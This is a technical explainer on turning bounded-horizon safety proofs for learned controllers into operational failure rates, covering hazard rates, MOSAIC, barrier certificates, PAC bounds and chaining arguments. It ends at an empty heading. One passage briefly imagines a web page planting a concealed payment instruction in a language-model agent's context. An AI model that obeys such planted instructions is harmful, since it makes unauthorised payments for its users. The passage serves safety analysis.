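# Converting bounded-horizon verification results into operational failure rates for autonomous agents

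## What a step-bounded guarantee and a yearly failure rate each measure

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system can behave. An autonomous agent is software that acts on its surroundings with little supervision, for example by flying an aircraft, steering a robot or working through tasks on a computer. A typical verification result for such an agent gives an upper bound on the probability that it will reach a failure state within a fixed number of steps, starting from any state in a given set. Insurers, regulators and forecasters instead need to know how many failures to expect per hour, mile or year of operation. Converting a probability over a few steps into a yearly rate takes one line of algebra, but the assumptions behind it are hard to justify because the proof does not by itself cover any later steps.

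### Agents, steps and failure states

The usual model of an agent consists of a controller and an environment. At each step, the controller observes the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The *API* documentation for Gym, a library of test environments for machine learning, calls one such exchange a timestep.

CartPole is a standard test environment of this kind. The controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep the pole hinged on top upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, an attempt fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, so the states beyond those limits are the failure states. For other agents the boundary is a choice, which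 *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, leaves to the engineer and the customer. A language-model agent's failure state might be a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account.

A Markov chain is a set of states together with, for each state, the probabilities of the states that can come next, which depend only on the present state. A controller with fixed behaviour, a description of how the environment responds and a description of random faults together form a Markov chain. In a Markov decision process, a state may offer several sets of probabilities, and a rule outside the model selects among them. These choices can be actions available to a controller, but in verification they often represent what the analyst has left unresolved. The analyst then assumes whichever selection makes failure most likely, so the answer is an upper bound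 on the probability of failure.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the step-bounded failure probability as the probability that a run starting in state s meets a failure state at some point from step 0 to step k. The number k is the horizon. Writing P(s, k) for this probability, they compute it by recursion:

- P(s, k) = 1 if s is a failure state.
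- P(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a failure state.
- Otherwise P(s, k) is the sum, over every possible next state s′, of the probability of moving from s to s′ multiplied by P(s′, k − 1).

As an invented example of the recursion, suppose a balancing robot can be steady, wobbling or fallen, and that fallen counts as failure. From steady, the robot stays steady with probability 0.99 and starts to wobble with probability 0.01. From wobbling, it recovers with probability 0.7, keeps wobbling with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.1. Over one step, the failure probability is 0 from steady and 0.1 from wobbling. Applying the recursion to these values gives 0.001 and 0.12 over two steps, and applying it again gives 0.00219 and 0.1247 over three.

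A guarantee has to hold wherever the agent starts. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the verification problem as checking, for a given horizon k and threshold, that the k-step failure probability stays at or below the threshold from every start state. The states that pass this check form the verified start set. If that set includes both the steady and wobbling states, the robot's three-step guarantee is 0.1247, even though a robot that starts steady falls within three steps only about twice in a thousand attempts.

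### Hazard, survival and failure rate

The terms for long-run failure come from reliability engineering. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit is still working after time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which surviving units fail at time t. NIST compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may change in the next. According to *Failure rate function*, a course page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the hazard multiplied by the length of a short interval is roughly the probability that a unit working at the start of the interval will fail during it.

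Hazard and survival can each be calculated from the other. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the relation as S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from time zero to t. The hazard at every moment therefore determines the whole distribution of failure times. When time runs in steps, the hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given survival so far. For the robot that starts steady, it is 0 at the first step, 0.001 at the second and about 0.0012 at the third.

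In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant, λ. The probability of surviving to time t is then exp(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. This mean is easy to misread as a safe lifetime. In NIST's example, λ is 0.01 per hour, so the mean time to failure is 100 hours, but 63% of units have failed by then.

"Failure rate" has two meanings. NIST reserves the term for the hazard of units that fail once and leave service. For repairable systems, NIST uses "rate of occurrence of failures", which is the rate at which the expected cumulative number of failures grows. Operators usually restart an agent after it fails, so the second meaning matters to an insurer, who needs the expected number of failures per unit of operation. The two rates are equal when the hazard is constant and each restart leaves the agent as good as new. They can differ when the hazard changes with time since the last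 restart.

A rate also needs a denominator, called the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which failures are counted. Exposure can be measured in hours, miles, tasks or agent-years. Ten copies of an agent that each run for a tenth of a year add up to one agent-year.

Failures per hour is a poor measure for systems that act only occasionally. A reactor protection system sits idle until something goes wrong, and then it must work. Engineers therefore use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a single occasion when it is needed. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives a required failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control. Comparing the two requires knowing how often demands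 occur. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, state that for a single protective layer, the rate of hazardous events equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. A system that fails once in a thousand demands therefore produces, on average, one hazardous event every 500 years at two demands a year, and one every 50 years at twenty demands a year.

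### The constant-hazard formula

Cut a year of operation into windows, each as long as the verified horizon. Let T be the length of a window in time and p the probability of failing within it. Under a constant hazard λ, the probability of surviving the window is exp(−λT), and it is also 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving for λ gives

rate = −ln(1 − p) / T

For small p, the rate is close to p / T, because −ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …. This approximation is half a percent too low at p = 0.01 and 28% too low at p = 0.5, where the full formula is necessary.

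Aircraft certification relies on the shortcut. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of times a failure condition occurs over the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. Analysts normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the failure on a flight of average length by that length in hours. For example, five chances in a billion on a five-hour flight become one in a billion per hour. The FAA also provides for cases in which this result differs significantly from the predicted average rate.

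Because S(T) = exp(−H(T)), the expression −ln(1 − p) / T is the average hazard over the window, even if the hazard varies within it. An analyst assumes a constant hazard only when applying that average to later windows.

If the balancing robot is reset to upright and steady after every fall, it falls once every 810 steps on average. This figure comes from solving two equations for the expected number of steps to a fall, one for each working state. Putting the steady-start probability, 0.00219 over three steps, into the formula gives one fall in 1,368 steps, which is far too optimistic because some later windows begin in the middle of a wobble. Using the worst-start value of 0.1247 instead gives one fall in about 23 steps. This estimate is conservative because every window begins in one of the two verified states, but it overstates the frequency of falls by a factor of about 35.

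### How far apart the two numbers are

A step-bounded guarantee is usually an upper bound for the worst state in the verified start set. It holds only within a model of the agent and its surroundings, and only through step k. A yearly failure rate is an average over the states and situations that arise in real use, with no step limit. Littlewood similarly notes that software's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. The bound can therefore overestimate failures for an agent that rarely visits its worst starting states, and underestimate them for an agent whose users take it outside the model.

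The two numbers differ even more in time scale. The standard CartPole environment runs at 50 steps a second, according to Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*. Bacci and Parker's verification algorithm MOSAIC reached a horizon of seven steps on this task, or 0.14 seconds. A year of continuous operation contains about 225 million such windows. Keeping the expected number of failures to at most one a year therefore requires a failure probability of no more than about 4.4 in a billion per window.

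Bounds that look strict for a single window become very weak over a year. If the agent's actual failure probability were one in a thousand per 0.14-second window, it would fail every 140 seconds on average, or about 225,000 times a year. At one in a million, it would still fail about 225 times a year. The flight-control requirement that Littlewood cites, 10⁻⁹ per hour, allows roughly 4 failures in 100 trillion such windows.

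Pole balancing has no practical need to run for a year, and the Farama Foundation version stops each attempt after 500 steps, or ten seconds, but the same arithmetic applies to any controller that corrects itself many times a second. Longer windows allow a much higher failure probability per window. If a proof about a language-model agent covered an hour of work, a year of continuous running would contain 8,766 windows, and a limit of one expected failure a year would allow a failure probability of about 1.1 in 10,000 per window.

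### The premises of the conversion

Engineers who use such rates write their assumptions into the model. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety case for a BMW system for automated driving in motorway traffic jams in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They assume a constant failure probability per demand for components that act on demand, and a constant failure rate over time for components that work continuously. In both cases they assume that failures are independent.

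Converting a verified agent's guarantee into a yearly failure rate requires those assumptions and some more. An agent that survives a window must end it inside the verified start set, so that the proof also applies to the next window. This is called the return condition. The analyst must know the exposure, meaning how many windows, encounters or tasks occur in a year of real use and which situations they involve. Failures must be independent across windows and across copies of the agent, or they will occur in clusters that a yearly average does not show. The probabilities must be stationary, meaning that they do not change with the length of a run or with later changes in software, users or surroundings. The model must also describe the deployed agent accurately, because the proof bounds only the failures that occur in the model.

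## What verification of a learned controller delivers

The conversion formula needs a value for p, the failure probability of one window. For a learned controller, that value comes from analysing a neural network, a function whose numerical settings come from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Simulation tests the network from only some of its infinitely many possible starting states, while verification covers all of them by reasoning about whole regions of states at once. Reasoning about regions loses accuracy, and the loss tends to grow with every step, so the proofs described below cover between a fraction of a second and 40 seconds unless the system has a special structure.

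### MOSAIC: seven steps of a balancing task

Bacci and Parker's algorithm MOSAIC takes a trained network, a deterministic model of the environment and a fault model as input. The network picks one action in each state. For each action, the fault model lists the sequences of actions that the hardware may carry out, with their probabilities. For example, an action might fail to execute, or it might "stick" and execute twice. In the experiments, every action executed twice with probability 0.2, and nothing else was random.

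The calculation would be easy from a single exact starting state. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps produce at most 2⁷ = 128 different runs. Covering a continuous region of starting states is difficult.

MOSAIC groups states into boxes, each defined by a range for every variable, such as a pole angle between 1 and 2 degrees. The network may choose different actions in different parts of a box, so the algorithm has to find where the choice changes. It adds a final layer to the network, whose output is negative wherever the network picks a given action and positive everywhere else, and calculates upper and lower bounds on that output over the box. If the upper bound is below zero, the network picks the action throughout the box. If the lower bound is above zero, the network never picks it there. If zero lies between the bounds, MOSAIC halves the box and repeats the check on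 each half, down to a set precision. Bacci and Parker adapted this procedure from branch and bound, a standard optimisation method.

For each piece and each possible fault, MOSAIC then computes a new box that contains every state the agent could reach next. The new box usually also includes some states the agent cannot reach. MOSAIC repeats this for k steps, or until a box contains at least one failure state, in which case the whole box counts as failed.

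The boxes form a Markov decision process whose probabilities come from the faults and whose nondeterministic choices determine which piece of a box contains the true state. Bacci and Parker prove that the worst-case k-step failure probability from a starting box in this process is an upper bound for every state in that box. The true probabilities may be well below this bound, because the worst-case choices can combine into a run that no real starting state would produce. To tighten the bounds, the algorithm splits the starting boxes with high bounds and repeats the analysis on the parts.

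Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum with two state variables and on CartPole, which has four. The controllers were small networks with three layers of 64 units. At a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum analysis produced about 160,000 abstract states, rising to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. It took roughly 50 minutes on a four-core desktop. CartPole needed up to about 75,000 abstract states and 30 minutes.

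Verification gives a bound on the failure probability for each part of the starting region, and for part of the pendulum's region that bound is zero. From those states, no combination of repeated actions can cause a failure within seven steps, but the pendulum might still fall at step eight. Entering p = 0 into the conversion formula would therefore give a failure rate of zero even if the controller lets the pendulum fall every few seconds.

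### Why the horizon is short

The main problem is that the boxes can grow even when the set of reachable states does not. In an invented example, each step of a system rotates its two-variable state by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of starting states keeps its size as it rotates. But the smallest upright box that encloses the tilted square has twice its area, and the analysis of the next step has to start from that box. After seven steps, the box has 128 times the area of the original square.

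Larger boxes also cross more boundaries where the network changes its action, so the algorithm has to split them more often. Each split and each possible fault adds more boxes to track. Smaller starting boxes help, but the number needed to fill a region grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces boxes with template polyhedra, whose flat sides face a fixed list of directions. Boxes and octagons are special cases. In the rotation example, an octagonal template fits the tilted square exactly, so the growth disappears. But each extra direction requires more computation, because the analysis must find how far the set of states extends in that direction.

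### Forty seconds of aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) covered a longer horizon on a more realistic problem. It analysed open-source networks loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The failure state is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The state includes the time left until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. This time starts at up to 40 seconds and drops by one second at each step, so an encounter lasts at most 40 steps.

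The randomness comes from how the aircraft move. The other aircraft accelerates upward, downward or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot responds to the previous instruction instead of the current one, to represent a short delay. The pilot also accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time after an instruction to manoeuvre.

MOSAIC follows boxes forward from the start. Katz and colleagues instead divide the whole state space into cells and calculate a failure probability for each. A separate verification tool first finds every instruction that the network could give somewhere in a cell. The probability for cell c is then

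P(c) = max over a of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ of P(c′))

Here a ranges over the instructions the network could give anywhere in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, and c′ ranges over the cells the aircraft could enter under that outcome. The formula resembles the recursion for a single state, but it also makes the worst-case assumptions that the network gives the most dangerous of these instructions and that the aircraft always move to the most dangerous cell they can reach.

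Both assumptions do less harm when cells are small. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell whenever the failure probabilities of the cells it could lead to differ by more than a threshold. They first tried this on a simplified problem in which the other aircraft's vertical speed is fixed at 90 feet per second downward:

| Threshold for splitting a cell | Cells | Computing time | Bound on collision probability |
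|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting of this kind | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, and also where the possible instructions differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and aircraft, so the bound falls from 1.0 to 0.0268 only because the method's error shrinks. The bound an analyst obtains therefore depends heavily on how long the computer runs. Stopping at the third row instead of the last would have made any converted failure rate 14 times higher.

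In the full model, where the other aircraft's vertical speed can vary, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound for any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation was 0.0605, for an encounter in which both aircraft are descending steeply and the other one is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. These are probabilities per encounter, so converting them to a rate per flight hour also requires the frequency of encounters.

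To see how much of this was overestimation, Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from various starting points. In their graphs, the proven bound is never below the simulated frequency and stays close to it, and they describe it as tight. The collision probabilities they calculated for the large lookup table that the networks imitate were similar but slightly lower. Much of the 4.7% in level flight therefore seems to come from the pessimistic assumptions about pilots rather than from loose reasoning about the network.

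This comparison cannot show that the method would be accurate for much rarer failures. If 1,000 simulations from one starting point produce no collision, the probability of a collision from that point could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An overestimate of one percentage point matters little when the failure probability is 5%, but it would make the method useless for checking a requirement of one in a million.

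### Barrier certificates

MOSAIC and the cell method both calculate probabilities one step at a time. A stochastic barrier certificate replaces this with a single function B, which gives every state a danger score. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use a function with these properties:

- B is never negative.
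- B is at most η in every starting state.
- B is at least 1 in every failure state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most its present value plus a constant c.

If such a function exists, the probability of failing within T steps from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀) + cT.

To prove this, we add to the score an allowance of c for each remaining step, so the total starts at B(x₀) + cT. Each step raises the expected score by at most c and removes c from the allowance, so the expected total never rises. If the agent fails, we stop the process there, with a total of at least 1. Because the total is never negative, its expected value at the end is at least the probability of failure. That probability is therefore at most B(x₀) + cT.

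A simple certificate for the balancing robot from the previous section scores the steady state 0, the wobbling state 10/81 (about 0.123) and the fallen state 1. From either working state, the expected score rises by exactly 1/810 per step. A robot that starts steady therefore falls within T steps with probability at most T/810. For three steps, the bound is 0.0037 and the exact probability is 0.00219. At 810 steps the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

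The slope of this bound, 1/810 per step, is also the robot's true long-run rate of falling when someone resets it to steady after each fall. The worst-start bound over three steps suggested one fall in 23 steps. The certificate gives a tighter bound because it separates the risk of a bad starting state, which counts once, from the risk that accumulates with each step. Its fourth property also holds in every safe state, so the same limit applies however long the robot has been running.

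Real certificates are rarely this tight, because the analyst has to find B among functions of some convenient form. Mazouz and colleagues search among polynomials. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second neural network to serve as B. It checks the required properties on a fine grid of states, with a safety margin for the states in between, and adds any violations to the training data. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so the training need not be reliable. The paper also constructs certificates that bound the failure probability from below, which MOSAIC does not. With both bounds, neither can differ from the true probability by more than the gap between them.

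Mazouz and colleagues applied their method to systems with two to six state variables and networks with up to 512 units per layer. For a CartPole model with one layer of 128 units, dividing the state space into 3,840 regions and finding a certificate took 225 minutes. The resulting c was 0.385, and the safety probability was at least 0.599. These two figures fit only a one-step horizon, and the bound on failure would exceed 1 by the third step.

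Their results were far better when they also added a second controller that intervenes only where the expected score rises too fast. This reduced c to one in a million. At 50 steps a second, a bound that rises by c at each step takes about five and a half hours to go from 0 to 1. Designing a controller so that a certificate exists may therefore extend the horizon more than using extra computation to verify a finished controller. The networks in this study represent the physics as well as the controller, so the guarantee does not cover errors in the learned physics.

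A controller can be safe even when the search for a certificate fails, because most existing barrier methods give conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026). The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for continuous-time systems that meet certain smoothness and noise requirements. Methods also differ in which starting states they cover. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) bounds the failure probability from one starting point. A guarantee for a whole set of starting points has to use the highest score in the set, η.

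### Guarantees for all time

If c = 0, the bound no longer depends on T, and B(x₀) is an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever fails. Zhi and colleagues prove this result for neural controllers. Such a certificate is useful only if the agent has some chance of never failing. The balancing robot is certain to fall eventually, because it keeps wobbling and every wobble carries a risk of falling. Any function that satisfies the conditions with c = 0 therefore gives the robot a score of at least 1 in every state.

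In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider systems with known, continuous dynamics and random disturbances that stay within fixed limits. They prove that such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state exactly when the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave under any disturbance within the limits. Mazouz and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which has no limits, so a bounded safe region contains no such set and the system will eventually fail.

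Proofs of permanent safety exist for learned controllers. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits the first technique for producing them to Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker's *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021), which encloses the system's reachable states in template polyhedra. If the enclosure stops growing before it touches a failure state, the controller is safe indefinitely.

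An all-time bound limits the probability of failure per start, so the limit on failures per year depends on how often the agent starts. With a bound of 0.01, an agent that starts once and runs all year has at most a 1% chance of failing. If operators restart it from a verified state every day, the limit is 3.65 expected failures a year.

### Step-wise and multi-step methods

Most verification tools for learned controllers do not produce a probability over several steps. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate step-wise methods, which examine a single decision, from multi-step methods, which follow the controller and its environment over time. A typical step-wise result is that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to move forward, for any sensor noise within a given range. Such a proof involves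 no model of how the environment responds, so it has no horizon and gives no p to convert. Marzari and colleagues add that a controller can pass such a check at every step and still fail, because small errors build up over a long run.

Only three entries in their table of methods are multi-step. One uses Lyapunov functions, which are closely related to barrier certificates, another monitors the controller with barrier functions while it runs, and the third checks rules about sequences of events. Step-wise tools have an international competition with shared test problems, but multi-step tools have no standard benchmarks, so the horizons that different papers report are difficult to compare. Four years after MOSAIC, Zhi and colleagues still cited the 50 minutes it needed for seven steps as an example of the limits of building explicit models. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues listed long horizons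 and rare failures among the open problems.

Controllers with memory are even harder to verify. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) discusses networks whose decisions depend on a running summary of past observations. One established approach rewrites the network as a longer one with a copy for each time step, but the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. Language-model agents are harder again, because the Transformer's internal operations violate the assumptions of many current tools and the agents' decisions depend on histories of varying length. According to Marzari and colleagues, existing methods have difficulty both scaling to such networks and representing those histories faithfully.

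### Proofs and statistical guarantees

A sound bound is proved from the model and holds for every state in the verified start set, however rarely the agent starts there. MOSAIC, the cell method and the barrier certificates of Zhi and colleagues all aim at sound bounds. A statistical guarantee, often called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), comes from a random sample. Its parameter ε limits the probability of failure or error, and δ is the probability that an unrepresentative sample made that limit wrong.

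Sampling is much faster. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision in a collision avoidance task, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Sampling also works on larger systems. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated drone racing with 12 state variables, twice as many as in the largest system that Mazouz and colleagues analysed.

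Smith and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of samples:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d)

where d is the number of quantities that the method adjusts to fit the sample. With d = 1, a risk limit of 1% and a δ of one in a thousand, N is about 1,600. Making δ ten times smaller adds only about 460 samples, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number by ten. Establishing the limit of 4.4 in a billion per window from the earlier CartPole example would take about 3.6 billion samples.

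Statistical guarantees also differ in what they cover. For Smith and colleagues, ε bounds the probability that a randomly drawn state is certified as safe but is actually unsafe. The certified set could therefore contain a small region where failure is certain, if random draws seldom land there. An agent that often starts in that region would fail at a rate far above ε. Wu and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because, with confidence 1 − δ, their bound on the failure probability holds from every state in the certified set. They can do this because they assume the dynamics are known and use samples only to learn about the disturbances.

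The sample also has to resemble actual use. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) assume that runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment, and call this assumption trivial. Yet their introduction lists differences between training and deployment states among the obstacles to safety. Marzari and Marchesini's narrower guarantee estimates, for one fixed observation, the share of possible memory states that would lead to an undesired action, so it again covers only a single decision.

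When an analyst converts a statistical guarantee into a yearly rate, the risk ε accumulates because it applies to each window. The risk δ applies once, to the sample behind the certificate, but if that sample was misleading, the bound may be wrong for every window in the year.

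## Chaining short windows into a year

The return condition fails when the agent survives a window but ends it in a state outside the verified start set. To reuse a proof in consecutive windows, an analyst needs a bound on the probability of this failure as well as the bound p.

### The chaining argument

Suppose that from every state in the verified start set, the agent has probability at most p of failing within a window of k steps, and probability at most q of surviving the window but ending outside the set. Then the agent survives the window and ends inside the set with probability at least 1 − p − q.

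Suppose the agent starts in the set and the first window goes well. The second window then begins in some state of the set. We do not know which one, but the bounds hold for all of them, so the second window also goes well with probability at least 1 − p − q. The probability that both go well is at least (1 − p − q)². Repeating the step gives, for m windows,

P(all m windows go well) ≥ (1 − p − q)^m

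If the agent fails at any point, at least one window has not gone well. Therefore

P(failure within m windows) ≤ 1 − (1 − p − q)^m ≤ m(p + q)

The proof has four premises:

- The bounds p and q hold for every state in the verified start set, including the worst one.
- The state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, call this the Markov property.
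- The same model describes every window, so p and q do not change.
- Survivors return to the verified start set, except with probability q. If q is zero, the return condition holds exactly.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) proves the closest published version, a theorem for tasks made of several subtasks. Each subtask has its own learned controller, a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The theorem requires that each controller have a minimum success probability from every entry state, and that all the exit states of one subtask lie inside the entry set of any subtask that can follow. The probability of completing the whole task is then at least the value obtained by chaining the minimum probabilities. For a robot that must cross ten rooms, with a success probability of at least 0.995 in each, this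 lower bound is 0.995^10, or about 0.951. A controller that has not reached an exit state when its time runs out counts as a failure, even if nothing bad has happened, so the failure probability in this theorem corresponds to p + q.

### Why the windows need not be independent

The chaining argument may seem to require independence because the expression (1 − p − q)^m looks like the rule for independent events, such as the chance of m heads in a row. Engineers who work with constant failure rates also tend to list independence among their assumptions, as in the BMW safety case.

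The proof multiplies conditional probabilities, so it does not require the windows to be independent. The probability that two events both occur is always the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For the balancing robot, the end of one window determines the start of the next, and a three-step window that begins with a wobble is 57 times as likely to end in a fall as one that begins steady. The windows are therefore strongly dependent, but the bound of 0.1247 still holds for all of them.

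The product formula requires p to bound each window's chance of failure whatever has happened in earlier windows, which the sum does not require. Suppose a fault will occur in exactly one of 100 windows, picked at random before the year begins. Seen from the start of the year, each window has a 1% chance of failure, and adding these chances gives the correct total of 100%. Using 1% as p in the product formula gives only 63%. That is too low because 1% is not a valid p here, as the last window is certain to fail if the first 99 were safe.

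Dependence still affects how much yearly totals vary around their average, because it can concentrate many failures in a few agents or weeks.

### The return condition in practice

The choice of verified start set trades p against q. If the balancing robot's set contains both the steady and the wobbling state, a robot that survives the window cannot end outside the set, so q is zero and p is 0.1247 over three steps. If the set contains only the steady state, p falls to 0.00219, but q rises to 0.01225 because the robot may end the window wobbling. Over 30 windows, the larger set gives an upper bound of 98% on the probability of a fall, and the smaller set gives 35%. The true probability for a robot that starts steady is 10%.

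Bacci and Parker report bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps, but not on q. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, already computes boxes that enclose every state the agent could occupy at the last step, so an analyst could bound p + q by also counting a final box as failed if any part of it lies outside the starting region.

Robotics experiments show how badly a chain can perform when the return condition does not hold. Engineers often train separate controllers, called skills, and run them one after another. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) reports results for chains of three skills from the BOSS-44 collection. Starting from their usual initial states, the individual skills succeeded 79.0% of the time on average. If each skill succeeded at that rate within a chain, about 49% of the chains would succeed. Instead, 88.5% got through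 the first skill, 34.3% through the second and only 7.6% through all three. The second skill therefore succeeded in 39% of the cases that reached it, and the third in 22%.

These figures alone do not prove that the starting states were the cause, because an average can hide one weak skill. *Long-VLA* (2025) provides a more direct comparison for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The same model performed worse on the same individual tasks when each began where the previous one had ended than when each began afresh.

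A skill can succeed by its own definition and still leave the robot, an object or the camera view in a state from which the next skill cannot run. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) therefore proposes checking, at the end of each skill, both that it has done its job and that the next skill can start. The second check is a version of the return condition.

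Developers can also train skills to fit together. They can widen the next skill's starting set to include the states in which the previous skill ends, but *BOSS* (2025) warns that this can make the state space grow significantly. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) instead runs each trained skill many times, stores the simulator's state at each success, and trains the next skill from random draws of those states. This prepares the next skill for typical endings but does not bound q, because a rare ending may never appear in the sample.

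### Counters, hidden memory and averages

Suppose a drone's battery lasts exactly eight steps, and a proof covers seven steps from a full charge. Then p is zero, but the drone is certain to crash at step eight, so an analyst who ignores q would wrongly predict a failure rate of zero. The chaining argument avoids this error. If the verified start set contains only the full charge, every window ends with a nearly empty battery, so q is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Adding every charge level to the set makes q zero but raises p to 1, because a drone with one step of charge left crashes within the window. The same applies to a program that stops when its log file fills the disk, and to any other system with a counter that moves towards a limit.

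Hidden memory is harder to notice. A language-model agent accumulates a context, the text of its instructions, messages and results so far. Suppose a proof covers an hour of work that starts from certain arrangements of files and permissions, with an empty context. After that hour, the files and permissions may again match the verified start set, so the return condition seems to hold. But the context may now include a web page with a concealed instruction to make a payment on Friday, which changes the probability of failure even though the recorded state is the same as before.

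The analyst can add the context to the state, but the proof must then cover every context the agent might have accumulated. Operators can instead clear the context after each window, but the agent then loses what it had learned about its task. Notes it saved in files survive the clearing and must be part of the state. Bacci and Parker avoid the problem by considering only controllers that always choose the same action in the same state. Neary and colleagues allow a controller to use its past observations, but they define its success probability from a fresh start in each entry state.

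When windows are chained, the average failure probability over starting states cannot replace the worst case. If 99 of 100 starting states are perfectly safe for one window and the other always leads to failure, the average failure probability is 0.01. Adding this for two windows suggests a limit of 2%, but if all the safe states lead to the dangerous one, every agent has failed by the end of the second window. Guarantees based on random samples often bound an average of this kind. The theorem of Neary and colleagues requires the lowest success probability over all entry states. They acknowledge that its exact value cannot be known in practice and estimate it from simulated runs, so their numerical results are less certain than the theorem.

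Dividing p by k to get a rate per step can also mislead. This is harmless when the analyst counts whole windows, since m windows contain mk steps, but for shorter runs it assumes that the risk is spread evenly across the steps. The robot's three-step bound of 0.1247 becomes about 0.042 per step, but a wobbling robot falls at the next step with probability 0.1. In single-step jobs that began in a wobble, the robot would fall more than twice as often as the divided figure allows. The valid bound for any run shorter than k steps is p itself, and for a longer run the analyst has to round up to a whole number of windows.

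### How soon the bound says nothing

Even when all the premises hold, m(p + q) eventually reaches 1, and a statement that the probability of failure is at most 1 is empty. With q = 0, the largest number of windows for which the bound stays below 1 is as follows:

| p per window | Largest m | Time covered by 0.14-second windows | Time covered by one-hour windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 14 seconds | 4 days |
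| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 23 minutes | 417 days |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 | 4.4 years | 114,000 years |

The product form never reaches 1, but it is only slightly more useful. It is about 63% at the limits in the table and 95% after three times as many windows.

The expected number of failures remains informative over longer periods because a bound on it is still useful above 1. Suppose operators return the agent to the verified start set after every failure and after every window that ends outside the set. Each window then starts in the set, so the expected number of failures in m windows is at most mp. With p = 0.01 per hour-long window, the bound for a year of continuous operation is about 88 expected failures.

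The true failure rate may be far lower. Limiting how much lower requires an upper bound on the probability of survival. Tkachev and Abate prove that if the probability of surviving one window is at most ρ from every working state, the probability of surviving m windows is at most ρ^m. For the robot, ρ over three steps is 0.99781, the value for a steady start. The earlier estimates of one fall in 23 steps and one in 1,368 are therefore proven upper and lower limits on the true rate.

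### Longer horizons and invariant sets

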